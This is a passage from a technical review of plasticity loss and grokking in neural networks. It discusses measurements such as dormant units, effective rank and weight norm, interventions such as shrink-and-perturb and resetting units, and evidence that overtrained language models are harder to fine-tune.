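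These results show that the two trends occur together, but Lewandowski and colleagues say they do not know what makes networks lose directions of curvature. Their count of these directions, the effective rank, also depends on how large the other eigenvalues of the Hessian are relative to the largest. If the eigenvalues are 10, 5, 1 and 0.1, the effective rank is 3. If the largest grows to 1,000 and the others stay the same, the effective rank drops to 1, although the loss curves as much as before in the other three directions. The falling rank and the rising sharpness that Lyle and colleagues measured may therefore partly be the same change. If so, the harm would come more from the largest eigenvalue, which forces a smaller learning rate, than from any missing direction.

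### Several causes that can act alone

The sign changes make sense if plasticity loss has more than one cause. *Disentangling the Causes of Plasticity Loss in Neural Networks* (2024) argues for several independent mechanisms, meaning that a remedy for one still leaves a network vulnerable to another, though the mechanisms may interact.

One mechanism is a shift in the summed inputs that units receive. After a network had memorized a set of labels, the researchers reshuffled them, and training first had to undo the network's confident but now wrong answers. During this phase, gradients pushed the summed input of many units up or down for all training images at once. Some units stopped activating, and others became linear "zombie" units. Once the network began to fit the new labels, the gradients became more varied and some units recovered. The damage depended on how abruptly the labels changed.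 With the total number of changes held equal, changing 1 per cent of the labels at a time did little harm, while changing 10 per cent at a time led to a much faster decline.

Weight growth is another measurement that might predict the loss of plasticity. Researchers trained several types of network on repeatedly randomized CIFAR-10 labels for 15 million steps. In networks with normalization layers, performance on new tasks declined smoothly as the weight norm rose. In networks without them, the norm grew quickly and then levelled off because units had saturated. They also found that weights can grow unevenly across layers, so the same learning rate affects parts of a network very differently.

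The third mechanism, large regression targets, does not require a change of task. The researchers trained networks to output random numbers for MNIST images, with a fixed constant added to every target, and then gave them new random targets. The larger the constant, the worse the networks fitted the new targets, whether or not the new targets included it. Layer normalization, which rescales a layer's activity separately for each input, reduced the effect but did not remove it.

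They attribute this to the network storing the constant along one direction of its features, which then becomes much larger than the others, as in the example with singular values of 100, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. Agents that learn from rewards run into this problem even when the experimenter doesn't build it in. In the image game, an agent that multiplies a reward by 0.99 for each step of delay comes to predict a total future reward of about 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 for every image, while the right action is worth only 1 more than a wrong one.

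Two kinds of evidence suggest that the mechanisms are independent. First, the researchers could cause damage through one mechanism while another was blocked. Large constants harmed networks even with layer normalization, and changing the labels harmed leaky-ReLU networks, whose units cannot become completely inactive. Second, they chose the best remedy for each mechanism separately and then combined the remedies. Layer normalization with weight decay left little plasticity loss over 20 tasks in three types of network, though large targets also required a different output format.

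The second part is harder to interpret than the first. Layer normalization stabilizes the inputs to units, but it also makes a layer's output insensitive to the scale of its incoming weights, which changes the effect of weight growth. The success of the combination therefore doesn't show how much each mechanism contributed.

Three networks that had lost plasticity, one through large targets and two through random labels, had similar tangent kernels. The researchers computed the kernel on 64 inputs for these networks and a fresh one. In the three that had lost plasticity, the entries linking different inputs were close to a low-rank matrix, so a training step on one input changed the outputs on many others in much the same way.

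Suppose, for example, that a kernel for two inputs has 1.01 in each diagonal entry and 1 in the entry linking the two inputs. Its eigenvalues are 2.01 and 0.01. If the new task requires both outputs to rise equally, gradient descent at a learning rate of 0.5 removes almost the whole error in one step. If it requires one output to rise and the other to fall by the same amount, each step removes half a per cent of the error, and halving it takes about 140 steps. A network whose kernel had 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere would halve either error in one step. However, comparing four kernels by eye does not test whether the kernel predicts the loss of plasticity, and the researchers present it as a diagnostic tool.

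### Several measurements on the same runs

Robine and colleagues compared several candidate measurements on the same networks. They trained a small convolutional network on the two-way ImageNet tasks of Dohare and colleagues, and an 18-layer residual network on the growing set of CIFAR-100 classes. They computed the measurements on five runs per method and the accuracies on ten or fifteen.

On CIFAR-100, the networks with the most dormant units were also the least accurate:

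| Method | Dormant units at the end | Test accuracy over the last tasks |
|---|---|---|
| ReDo, which resets dormant units | 62.3% | 72.7% |
| Continued training with no remedy | 50.0% | 74.4% |
| Shrinking the weights and adding noise | 19.5% | 75.5% |
| Continual backpropagation, which resets little-used units | At most 5% | 76.7% |
| Penalty pulling weights towards their starting values | At most 5% | 76.9% |
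| Control of each unit's firing rate | At most 5% | 78.0% |

A network trained from scratch at each stage reached 76.6 per cent. ReDo ended with more dormant units than the untreated network, although it is meant to remove them. The share of dormant units ranks the three worst methods correctly but is little help in ranking the others, whose accuracies differ by up to 1.3 points.

On the ImageNet tasks, the share of dormant units did not reveal a serious failure in the network trained with ReDo. The untreated network had the most dormant units and the lowest accuracy, 79.0 per cent. ReDo kept the share close to zero but reached only 81.7 per cent, while continual backpropagation, added to the same network, reached 88.8 per cent. Most units in the ReDo network responded to between 75 and 95 per cent of inputs, so they were active but nearly linear.

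The other measurements meant different things on the two benchmarks. One of them was the spectral norm, the largest factor by which a layer's weight matrix can stretch its input.

| Measurement | ImageNet tasks | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average weight size | Below 0.13 without batch normalization, above 0.54 with it | Smallest in the networks with the most dormant units |
| Largest spectral norm of any layer | Untreated network only fifth | Highest in the networks with the most dormant units |
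| Effective rank | 92 for the untreated network, 257 to 333 for variants with batch normalization and weight decay | No reliable order |

The CIFAR-100 result for weight size contradicts the usual expectation that large weights signal lost plasticity. Across eight methods, those with a larger share of dormant units tended to have smaller weights (rank correlation −0.95). All eight used the same weight decay, and Robine and colleagues explain that decay keeps shrinking the weights of dormant units while no gradient rebuilds them, so small weights in these networks were a symptom of damage. On the ImageNet tasks, the comparison of weight sizes is confounded because the researchers tuned the settings of each configuration separately. The untreated network trained at a learning rate of 0.001, and the one with batch normalization and weight decay at 0.03.

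They recommend the firing rate instead, the share of inputs on which a unit's summed input is positive. A rate near 0 indicates a silent unit and a rate near 1 indicates a unit that acts linearly, so the distribution of rates shows the problem with ReDo that the dormant share did not. They favour a rate of one half on theoretical grounds, because a unit that is on for half the inputs carries one bit of information about which input it received, while a unit that is on for 10 per cent carries 0.47 bits. Accuracy rose on both benchmarks as they held the rates closer to one half.

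A firing rate of one half was not always best, though. The most accurate configuration on the ImageNet tasks, at 91.2 per cent, used a form of layer normalization that left the rates spread from 0 to 100 per cent, and forcing its units to a rate of one half lowered accuracy to 90.7 per cent. The firing rate also doesn't show whether units duplicate each other. Two identical units that are each on for half the inputs together carry only one bit. The firing rate would therefore also not have revealed the problem in the experiment by Zhao and colleagues.

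Rescaling a ReLU unit changes its dormancy score but not its firing rate, because multiplying the unit's summed input by a positive number does not change the input's sign. Firing rates therefore cannot distinguish networks that have the same function but different tangent kernels because of such rescaling.

### Why a measurement that works in one network fails in another

Within one architecture and one training recipe, some measurements do indicate severe damage. The share of dormant units identified the worst networks in the CIFAR-100 experiment, and effective rank identified the failing network on the ImageNet tasks. These associations come from comparing methods, and they appear when the damage is already visible in the accuracy. None of the experiments tested whether a measurement could predict which of several networks with equal current performance would learn a new task faster. The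 probes of Lyle and colleagues come closest because they were run after the measurement, but the correlations were weak.

Measurements are hard to carry over to other networks partly because each covers only some of the ways in which networks lose plasticity. A count of silent units cannot detect damage in a leaky-ReLU network. A count of linear units can also mislead, because a network with no activation function consists entirely of linear units yet keeps its plasticity. Razavi Rohani and colleagues found no decline in the training accuracy of such networks on any of five benchmarks, although these networks were less accurate overall than networks with nonlinear units.

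The training recipe can also reverse the meaning of a measurement. Larger weights slow learning in scale-invariant layers but speed it up in the two-weight network. With weight decay, a falling weight norm can mean either that training has found a solution with smaller weights or that units have died.

The outcome to predict also varies between experiments. In *Activation by Interval-wise Dropout*, Park, Han and colleagues (2025) trained an eight-layer network on MNIST with new random labels for each task, and its ability to fit them declined more when they used more dropout. In a warm-start experiment on CIFAR-100, however, dropout raised test accuracy by 10.9 points after a warm start and 10.1 after a fresh one. A measurement that predicted how well a network fits random labels could therefore predict its accuracy on unseen images poorly.

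The tangent kernel is the only one of these measurements whose link to learning follows from mathematics rather than from a correlation. But it predicts learning only for small steps of gradient descent on a known task. In the example with two inputs, the same weights learn one task in one step but need about 140 steps to get halfway through another, so no single number computed from the weights alone could rank networks for every task they might face next.

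## Interventions on weight scale, learning rate and inactive units

In many experiments, the weight norm falls when a network groks and rises as a network loses plasticity. Neither correlation establishes causation, but experimenters can test for it by setting the norm directly. For example, if a network still groks when its norm cannot fall, a falling norm is not necessary for grokking.

Most interventions also change something other than the property they target. For example, doubling every weight in a three-layer ReLU network without biases multiplies its outputs by eight, which changes the loss and the next gradient. If the network then trains differently, the cause could be the new outputs, which an ordinary test would have shown, rather than a hidden property of the weights. An intervention that leaves the outputs unchanged is therefore a stronger test of whether hidden properties affect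 later training.

| Intervention | Immediate effect on the outputs |
|---|---|
| Raising the learning rate | None |
| Shrinking the weights of a scale-invariant network | None |
| Enlarging the starting weights | A change, unless the last layer is zero |
| Shrinking all the weights of a ReLU network without biases or normalization | Same answers, less confidence |
| Giving a silent unit new incoming weights and zero outgoing weights | None on inputs where the unit was silent |
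| Pulling the weights towards their starting values | A small change at every step |

In their definition of plasticity loss, Klein and colleagues represent such changes as a separate function that acts on the weights before each round of training. They note that this function could be treated as part of the optimizer, but that keeping the two apart makes it easier to see which mechanism is at work.

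### Large starting weights and delayed generalization

Liu and colleagues explain grokking by how the training and test losses depend on the weight norm. They trained networks at many fixed norms, rescaling the weights after every step, and recorded the losses that each network reached. The training loss was high at small norms and close to zero above a certain norm. The test loss was lowest near a critical norm w_c and rose on both sides of it. On this account, a network that starts with a norm w₀ well above w_c quickly fits the training data and then hardly moves, because the gradient has almost vanished. Weight decay of strength λ then shrinks the norm as w₀e^(−λt), and the network generalizes when the norm reaches w_c, after a time

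$$t \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\ln\frac{w_0}{w_c}.$$

Time in the formula is the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate. In a test of the formula, a small "student" network learned from 100 examples to copy a "teacher", a network of the same shape with different random weights. With half the usual starting weights, the student generalized quickly at every strength of weight decay (λ). With twice the usual starting weights, it never generalized without decay, but it generalized slowly at a λ of 0.03 and sooner at a λ of 1. If w₀ is twice w_c, the formula gives delays of about 77,000 and 2,300 steps at the learning rate used, 0.0003. The time to generalize was inversely proportional to λ, while the time to fit the training data did not depend on it. The inverse relation also held for a transformer trained on addition modulo 113, over about two orders of magnitude.

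Enlarged weights delayed generalization on ordinary data too, but only when the training set was small. A network trained on 1,000 film reviews, with starting weights six times the usual size, fitted the reviews within about 100 steps but began to generalize only after about 1,000 steps. Conversely, Liu and colleagues took the transformer that normally groks on modular addition and held its weight norm at 0.8 times the usual starting value. Its training and test accuracy then rose almost together.

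These experiments show that the scale of the starting weights affects when a network generalizes, but they do not isolate the effect of scale. In one test on handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues multiplied the starting weights of a three-layer ReLU network by nine. Without biases, that would multiply the starting outputs by 729, so the network would begin with very large errors as well as large weights.

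In the efficiency account of Varma and colleagues, by contrast, the norm falls because the network has found a solution that works with a smaller norm. With weight decay, both accounts predict that the norm falls around the time a network generalizes, so observing the fall does not help distinguish them.

Lyu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Dichotomy of Early and Late Phase Implicit Biases Can Provably Induce Grokking*, point out a more basic problem with the idea of a good range of weight norms. Multiplying all the weights of a ReLU network without biases by the same positive number doesn't change the class it predicts for any input, so the network can represent the same classifiers at every norm. If the norm matters, it must be because it affects how training proceeds.

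### Starting with lazy training

One way for the norm to affect training is through lazy and rich training. Kumar, Bordelon and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking as the Transition from Lazy to Rich Training Dynamics*, propose that a network groks when it first fits its training data with nearly fixed features and only later changes them. Large starting weights are one way to make training lazy. Another is to multiply the network's output by a large constant α. Kumar and colleagues also subtract the starting output, so the network they train is

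$$\tilde f(x) = \alpha\,\big[f(x,\theta) - f(x,\theta_0)\big],$$

where θ₀ are the starting weights. This function is zero at the start for every α. To raise its output by 1, f has to change by only 1/α, so at a large α the weights barely move and the features stay almost fixed. Multiplying the output by α also multiplies the tangent kernel by α², so they divide the learning rate by α². Networks with different values of α then have the same starting weights, the same starting outputs and the same initial speed of learning.

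Changing the output scale α controlled the delay in every setting tested. In Liu and colleagues' digit experiment, lowering α while keeping the enlarged starting weights gradually shortened the delay, which vanished at an α of 0.0001. In a one-layer transformer trained on modular addition with weight decay, as in Nanda and colleagues' work, the delay almost disappeared at an α of 0.15 and grew at larger values. In a two-layer network, α and the scale of the starting weights σ acted mainly through the product σ²α, so doubling the starting weights had about the same effect as quadrupling α. The large norm in Liu and colleagues' experiments thus seems to have mattered because it made training lazy.

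Kumar and colleagues also observed grokking in a network whose weight norm rose throughout training. The two-layer network learned addition modulo 23 from 90 per cent of the pairs by plain gradient descent without weight decay. This agrees with Prieto and colleagues' findings with StableMax.

A model whose target is a quadratic function of D inputs helps explain which tasks produce a delay between fitting the training data and generalizing. A parameter ε sets how strongly the network's starting features respond to quadratic functions. If those features stay fixed, the network needs about D²/(2ε) examples to generalize, or 10,000 when D is 100 and ε is 0.5. If the features can change, the number of examples needed grows only roughly in proportion to D. With a dataset between these sizes, the network first finds a "lazy" solution, which relies on its starting features and fits the training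 data but fails on unseen data. It generalizes once its features adapt. A smaller ε lengthened the delay but lowered the final test loss, because a network with poor starting features had to learn better ones.

In another experiment, they changed the task instead of the network. They computed the eigenvectors of the starting tangent kernel, which are the label patterns that the lazy network learns at different speeds, and used them as training labels. With the fastest pattern, training and test loss fell together. With the 70th, the network grokked, and with the 100th it never generalized. So whether a network grokked depended on how well its starting kernel matched the task. An experimenter can measure this match before training, but only if the labels are available.

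Lyu and colleagues tested how weight scale affects networks that start with the same function. They trained two-layer ReLU networks on addition modulo 97, using 40 per cent of the pairs and a weight decay of 0.0001. Training accuracy reached 100 per cent within a million steps, and test accuracy jumped after about ten times as many steps. They then multiplied the starting weights by factors of up to 100, with the last layer set to zero so that every network began by outputting zero. Test accuracy jumped later when the factor was larger. Networks that began with identical outputs thus generalized at very different times because of their hidden weights, although the function they shared was trivial. Unlike Kumar and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues did not adjust the learning rate, so the larger weights also changed the initial speed of training.

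They also proved when the switch happens in networks whose outputs scale with a power of their weights, as long as the starting scale α is large and the weight decay λ is small. It comes at a time of about

$$t \approx \frac{\ln\alpha}{\lambda}.$$

Before the switch, weight decay shrinks the norm of the weights while their direction hardly changes. Because the weights are large, tiny changes of direction are enough to fit the data, and the network behaves like a fixed-kernel classifier. Once decay has removed the excess scale, the direction has to change substantially, and training moves towards the solution that separates the classes with the smallest norm. At a λ of 0.0001, the formula puts the switch at about 23,000 time units for an α of 10 and 46,000 for an α of 100. The proof also shows that the switch becomes sharper as α grows, with its duration shrinking to a vanishing fraction of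 the time before it. The proof covers gradient flow and smooth activations, which excludes ReLU.

Like Liu and colleagues' formula, this one divides the logarithm of the starting scale by the decay strength λ. Their finding that the delay is inversely proportional to λ therefore fits both explanations, so it cannot establish that a network generalizes because its norm has reached a favourable value.

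A smaller weight norm does not always help. Lyu and colleagues constructed data on which the early kernel solution generalizes and the later small-norm solution does not. Test accuracy reached 100 per cent and then dropped sharply, while training accuracy stayed perfect. They call this misgrokking. The late collapse that Prakash and Martin observed is similar, but their main networks had no weight decay, so this mechanism does not directly explain it.

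*A Theoretical Framework for Grokking* (2025) interprets weight decay as a factor that triggers or accelerates the move from lazy to rich training. Lyu and colleagues' networks still generalized perfectly without weight decay, but gradually. *Position* (2025) describes grokking as the result of a poor starting point and lists other changes that remove the delay in generalization, such as larger targets or smaller inputs.

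The lazy-to-rich account also offers an explanation for why generalizing solutions take longer to learn, which Varma and colleagues left open. If the starting features do not suit the task, the network can use them to memorize immediately but has to change them to generalize. Efficiency instead concerns which of the two solutions the network ends up with once both are available. The experiments on α do not test the role of efficiency, because none of them reduced the dataset of a network that had already generalized.

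### Holding the norm fixed and raising the learning rate

In a study that applies lessons from grokking to changing data, Lyle and colleagues test whether the weight norm matters because it affects the effective learning rate. If so, weight decay might help only by keeping that rate from falling.

Lyle and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention block for a million steps on addition modulo 117, with 20 per cent of the pairs as training data. They tried many combinations of learning rate and weight decay, first with the weight norm free to change and then with the weights periodically rescaled to their starting norm. Nearly all the networks fitted the training data, usually within about 1,000 steps. With the norm fixed, the networks generalized quickly and consistently across random seeds. With the norm free, consistent generalization required strong weight decay, and the learning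 rate affected grokking more than the decay did.

Generalization therefore did not require the norm to fall below its starting value, but the result is still compatible with Varma and colleagues' efficiency theory. At a fixed norm, a more efficient circuit produces larger logits, which lower the loss, so training can favor that circuit even when the total norm cannot change.

The experiment is less conclusive about the effective learning rate. This transformer had no layer normalization, so rescaling its weights changed its outputs. A fixed norm also limits how large the logits can grow, which could have delayed or prevented the softmax collapse that Prieto and colleagues describe. Repeating the sweep with StableMax, or in higher precision, would show how much of the benefit came from avoiding rounding errors.

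When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalization and held the weight norm fixed, the networks failed to generalize. They attribute this to the attention layers, which decide how much each position in the input draws on the others. Layer normalization made the inputs to attention much larger, so attention concentrated on few positions and became hard to train. Networks can usually compensate by shrinking the matrices that compute attention, but the fixed norm prevented this. Applying weight decay to layer normalization's scale parameters, the learned numbers that multiply its output, restored generalization. A high effective learning rate is therefore not sufficient for generalization.

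Their cleanest intervention was a late increase in the learning rate. They trained the network that had layer normalization, a fixed norm and decaying scale parameters at a learning rate too low for grokking, in some runs for several hundred thousand steps. They then raised the rate and gradually lowered it again. Raising it to 0.01 caused grokking even after the longest periods at the low rate, but raising it to 0.001 did not. They also tracked how much the features changed, using the similarities between the hidden activity for different examples and the set of units active on each input. The features changed more when the rate was raised to 0.01 than when it was raised to 0.001.

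Changing the learning rate does not itself alter the weights or the outputs, so the different results at 0.01 and 0.001 cannot come from a difference in behaviour when the rate changed. In a network whose outputs do not depend on the scale of its weights, raising Adam's learning rate tenfold has the same effect as dividing all the weights by ten. If this transformer were fully scale-invariant, two copies with identical outputs but weights that differ tenfold in size would respond to the same learning rate as differently as these runs did. It was only partly scale-invariant, so the equivalence is approximate.

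Test accuracy on this task can rise without a network having found the general method. A network that has learned only that the order of the two numbers does not matter can answer about 20 per cent of the test pairs correctly. Some networks scored below that level before they grokked.

### The same method on changing data

Grokking requires a network to replace features that came from its random starting weights, whereas after a warm start it must replace features it has learned. Lyle and colleagues tested whether a higher effective learning rate also helps after a warm start, using image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10. Each network trained for 70 epochs on 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the images and then for 70 epochs on all of them. The runs that began with 100 per cent were the baseline, since their data did not change, and each condition had five random seeds.

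All the networks in the main comparison returned to a high learning rate at the start of the second stage, but only some had their weights rescaled to keep the norm fixed. The rescaled networks ended with the same test accuracy regardless of the size of the first dataset, while the accuracy of the others still depended on that size. The updates were of similar size in both groups, but the features changed less in the second stage without rescaling.

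A simplified calculation by Lyle and colleagues shows why. They treat the gradient as random noise of size σ and consider a layer whose outputs do not depend on the scale of its weights. One step rotates the layer's activity by an angle whose tangent is about ησ/α, where η is the learning rate and α the scale of the weights. If ησ is 0.1, the angle is 5.7 degrees at a scale of 1 and 0.57 degrees at a scale of 10. Raising the learning rate therefore leaves the angle about the same if the weights have grown by the same factor.

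Raising the learning rate closed the gap even when the increase did not coincide with the new data. Five cycles of rising and falling rates closed it, with the data changing in the middle of the third cycle. An automatic rule that raised the rate when the loss changed suddenly also closed it. Removing either the rule or the fixed norm made the results worse. In some runs with different learning rates for different layers, the gap closed fully only when the rate in the second stage was ten times the rate in the first.

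Lyle and colleagues also counted inactive units in these runs and found larger gaps in training conditions with more of them. But within a condition, networks that began with less data could have relatively more inactive units without a large gap. The count therefore helped to compare training conditions but was a poor guide to how much damage a particular first dataset did.

Lyle and colleagues got mixed results with two agents that learn Atari games from rewards, a deep Q-network and Rainbow, which extends it with several improvements. When Rainbow trained with a fixed weight norm at the usual pace of one update per four game steps, repeatedly cycling the learning rate worked better than keeping it constant or resetting the network's weights, though results varied widely between games. Cycling did about as well as a single gradual decrease, and final scores were similar whatever the number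 of cycles, so the benefit probably came from spending enough time at useful learning rates rather than from returning to high ones.

When the agents made four times as many updates per game step, learning rate cycles often helped a deep Q-network but made it unstable in some games, including Seaquest and Krull. Ending the cycles after 40 million frames and continuing at a low, constant rate greatly improved both agents. In the first of these tests, the deep Q-network had neither a fixed norm nor weight decay, so its gains came from changes in the learning rate and provide little evidence about the effect of weight scale. Agents also generate their own training data, so an early gain in score changes the data they learn from later.

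### Shrinking the weights and adding noise

The shrink-and-perturb method of Ash and Adams changes the weights instead of the learning rate. Before each new round of training, it replaces every weight θ by

$$\theta \leftarrow s\,\theta + p,$$

where s is between 0 and 1 and p is a small random number. An s of 1 without noise is a warm start, and an s of 0 is a fresh start. In their main test, a residual network received CIFAR-10 images 1,000 at a time and trained to convergence after each delivery. An s of 0.6 was enough to match retraining from scratch, and some smaller values gave better accuracy than retraining and still saved time.

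Ash and Adams attribute the gain to more balanced gradients. A warm-started network already fits its old images, so those images produce tiny gradients, while new images produce large ones. Shrinking the weights makes the network less confident, which raises the loss on the old images and brings the two sets of gradients closer in size. Adding a lot of noise without shrinking also balanced the gradients, but it damaged what the network had learned, lengthened training and did not fully close the gap. Penalties on large weights or on confident answers did not close it either.

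Another possible explanation is that shrink-and-perturb raises the effective learning rate. Most layers of their residual network feed into batch normalization, which largely removes the effect of weight scale on the output. Shrinking such a layer to 0.6 of its size multiplies its effective learning rate by about 2.8 under gradient descent and 1.7 under Adam. Lyle and colleagues closed the gap with a fixed norm and a higher learning rate, which is consistent with this explanation. It would also explain why shrinking only the last layer, which batch normalization does not follow, was not enough. But shrink-and-perturb changes the confidence, the effective learning rate and the random part of the weights together, so its success does not show which of them caused the warm-start problem.

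Shrink-and-perturb also improves networks trained on fixed data. In *When Does Re-initialization Work?*, Zaidi, Berariu and colleagues (2022) trained more than 15,000 image classifiers to compare ways of partly resetting weights during training. They divided each run into stages and applied shrink-and-perturb between them, with an s of 0.4 and noise equal to a tenth of a fresh set of starting weights. The total number of steps was the same as in ordinary training. The table gives test accuracies for two recipes, one without other regularization and one with carefully tuned data augmentation, weight decay and a learning rate schedule.

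| Dataset | Basic recipe: ordinary training | Basic recipe: shrink-and-perturb | Tuned recipe: ordinary training | Tuned recipe: shrink-and-perturb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 83.8% | 88.8% | 95.0% | 94.7% |
| CIFAR-100 | 55.5% | 63.1% | 77.9% | 77.5% |
| Tiny ImageNet | 39.6% | 41.5% | 59.1% | 59.0% |

The gains in the basic recipe cannot come from repairing damage done by a change of data, because the data did not change. They suggest that shrink-and-perturb also works as a regularizer, and other regularizers can supply the same benefit. Ash and Adams used no data augmentation or learning rate schedules, so their experiments resemble the basic recipe, where some gain is expected anyway. But they found that warm-started networks still did worse than fresh ones when both had weight penalties, so that kind of regularization does not explain the whole effect.

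Under the tuned recipe, shrink-and-perturb still improved accuracy significantly when some training labels were deliberately made wrong. On Tiny ImageNet with correct labels, it reached 61.0 per cent accuracy when each stage also learned to imitate the previous stage's network. Even where it did not raise the best accuracy, it made accuracy less sensitive to learning rate and weight decay.

### Resetting inactive units

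ReDo, the method of Sokar and colleagues, resets only the units whose dormancy score is below a threshold. At regular intervals, it gives these units new random incoming weights and sets their outgoing weights to zero. Applied to network D in the earlier example, this can produce network C, which can learn the target that D could not. In this example, the reset leaves the network's outputs unchanged and removes the only obstacle to learning the target, so it proves that the silent unit caused D's failure.

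Such a clear conclusion is rarely possible in larger networks. If the threshold for counting a unit as inactive is above zero, some of the reset units were still contributing, and removing them changes the outputs. The reset also adds new random features, and the new incoming weights are often smaller than the trained ones, which can raise the effective learning rate. A gain after a reset could come from any of these changes.

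Continual backpropagation, the method of Dohare and colleagues, resets a few units at a time throughout training. It scores each unit by a running average of the size of the unit's activity multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, and replaces the lowest-scoring units at a fixed rate. It protects new units for a while, because they start with zero outgoing weights and would otherwise be replaced first. In a layer of 1,000 units, a replacement rate of 0.0001 means replacing one unit every ten steps. Rescaling a ReLU unit changes its dormancy score but not this score.

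The comparison by Robine and colleagues helps separate the effect of dormant units from other kinds of damage. On the two-way ImageNet tasks, ReDo nearly eliminated dormant units but gained far less accuracy than continual backpropagation, so most of the loss in the untreated network cannot have come from dormant units as the score defines them. The CIFAR-100 results are weaker evidence about cause, because ReDo left more dormant units than ordinary training did and so could not show the effect of removing them.

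In warm-starting experiments by Lee and colleagues, resets sped up fitting but did not improve generalization. This suggests that inactive units can also slow fitting without causing poor generalization.

### Pulling the weights towards their starting values

Ordinary weight decay pulls every weight towards zero. A related method pulls each weight towards its own starting value θ₀:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\nabla L(\theta) - \eta\lambda\,(\theta-\theta_0).$$

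Decay towards the starting weights can revive a silent unit that ordinary decay leaves silent. Suppose the second unit of network D started with an incoming weight of 1 and a bias of −0.5, and training then moved them to 0 and −5. If ηλ is 0.0001, this decay makes the unit respond to inputs near 1 again after about 24,000 steps. Until then the unit has no effect on the outputs, so a test would not show the recovery. The method does not revive a unit that was already silent with its starting weights. It can also separate two units that training has made identical, if they started out different, because it pulls each towards its own starting weights.

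In Robine and colleagues' CIFAR-100 experiment, a penalty of this kind raised accuracy to about the level of networks trained from scratch. But the penalty simultaneously limits weight growth, revives inactive units and separates similar ones, so it is unclear which effect caused the gain. In Power and colleagues' grokking experiments, weight decay towards the starting weights helped slightly less than decay towards zero. This could be because the starting features were poorly suited to the task, but they did not test that explanation.

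Klein and colleagues reviewed about 50 ways to reduce plasticity loss in agents that learn from rewards. They concluded that general-purpose regularization from ordinary supervised learning consistently outperformed methods designed to preserve plasticity. A method can therefore work well without correcting the particular fault it targets.

Pulling the weights towards a new random set of the same scale as the starting weights would help to separate the effects. This would limit the norm and revive many silent units as well as a pull towards the starting weights does, but it would not keep the network near its original position. If it preserved plasticity equally well, only the scale and variety of the starting weights would matter, not their particular values. A third group, with weights only rescaled to their starting norm, would show how much of the benefit comes from scale alone.

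## Evidence from language models

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a large body of text. In fine-tuning, it trains further on a much smaller dataset, for example to follow instructions. Developers judge a pretrained model by its loss on held-out text and its scores on benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). Both measure current performance, and the experiments on small networks suggest that two models with equal scores could still respond differently to fine-tuning.

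Fine-tuning can suffer from both plasticity loss and catastrophic forgetting. A model whose outputs change a lot with each training step may both learn and forget quickly, so reducing one problem can worsen the other. Studies of language models do not always distinguish the two.

### Longer pretraining and weaker fine-tuned models

Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, studied three open models with published snapshots from pretraining. OLMo-1B has about a billion weights, and OLMo-2-7B and LLM360-Amber have about seven billion each. The six snapshots of OLMo-1B were taken after 0.04 to 3.1 trillion tokens of pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned each snapshot to follow instructions, using either 180,000 examples from the Anthropic-HH dataset or 200,000 from TULU. In a third experiment, they connected the models to a vision system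 and trained them to answer questions about images. For each snapshot, they tried several learning rates and kept the rate that worked best on the fine-tuning task.

Before fine-tuning, OLMo-1B kept improving on every benchmark as pretraining went on. After fine-tuning on Anthropic-HH, the snapshot pretrained on 3 trillion tokens did worse than the one pretrained on 2.3 trillion. It scored up to 3 per cent lower on AlpacaEval, where another language model judges responses, and about 2 per cent lower on ARC, a set of science questions. It did only as well as the fine-tuned snapshot from 1.5 trillion tokens, halfway through pretraining. Springer and colleagues call this catastrophic overtraining.

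The decline did not appear in every test. In the image experiment, scores on some general benchmarks fell with longer pretraining, but scores on the image questions kept rising. OLMo-2-7B showed no such decline at up to 3 trillion tokens. For OLMo-1B, only one of the six snapshots comes after 2.4 trillion tokens, so the evidence for a decline depends heavily on that snapshot, although the researchers averaged over three fine-tuning runs. They also mention that *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that models trained beyond convergence transferred better to later tasks. They do not think this contradicts their own finding, because pretraining on web text rarely converges.

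### Growing sensitivity to changes in the weights

The snapshots of OLMo-1B came from a single run with a falling learning rate, so they differed in learning rate as well as in the number of tokens they had been trained on. To remove this difference, Springer and colleagues pretrained their own models of 15 to 90 million parameters on 4 to 128 billion tokens of web text, lowering the learning rate to zero by the end of every run.

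They first added random noise to the pretrained weights. They scaled the noise in each layer to the size of that layer's initial weights, so it was equally large after short and long pretraining. They then measured perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, on web text. The noise raised perplexity more in models that had trained for longer. As pretraining continued, the perplexity after adding noise fell while the gains from pretraining outweighed this growing damage, then rose once the damage outweighed the gains. The turning point came earlier with stronger noise.

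Weight noise can harm networks with the same function to different degrees, as Braun and colleagues showed. If the noise is small and has standard deviation γ, and H is the Hessian of the loss, the average loss at a minimum rises by about

$$\tfrac12\,\gamma^2\,\mathrm{Tr}\,H,$$

where Tr H is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues. In the two-weight network that has learned the target 2, this sum is a² + b². Noise of 0.1 on each weight therefore raises the loss by 0.02 if the weights are equal and by 0.5 if they are (10, 0.2). In the language models, strong noise raised the loss well above this estimate. Curvature at the trained weights thus explains only part of their sensitivity.

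Fine-tuning gave similar results. At a fixed learning rate, it moved the weights about the same distance however long pretraining had lasted, but it raised perplexity on web text more after longer pretraining. Choosing the best learning rate for each model helped in some cases. Even then, of the six tasks plotted, long pretraining led to worse performance on the new task in two and to more forgetting, measured by perplexity on web text, in four.

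Springer and colleagues also analyse a linear network with two layers, d inputs and d outputs, in which the pretraining task consists of patterns with strengths σ₁ > σ₂ > … > σ_d. Starting from small weights, the network learns the patterns one at a time, strongest first. Learning pattern n lowers the loss by σ_n². But it also gives noise something new to disturb, at a cost of 2dγ²σ_n. After noise, the loss therefore changes by at least

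$$(2d\gamma^2 - \sigma_n)\,\sigma_n.$$

Pretraining stops lowering the loss after noise once the next pattern is weaker than 2dγ², which is 0.5 when d = 100 and γ = 0.05. Learning a pattern of strength 3 lowers this loss by 7.5, and learning one of strength 1 lowers it by 0.5. Learning one of strength 0.4 raises it by 0.04, while lowering the loss without noise by 0.16.

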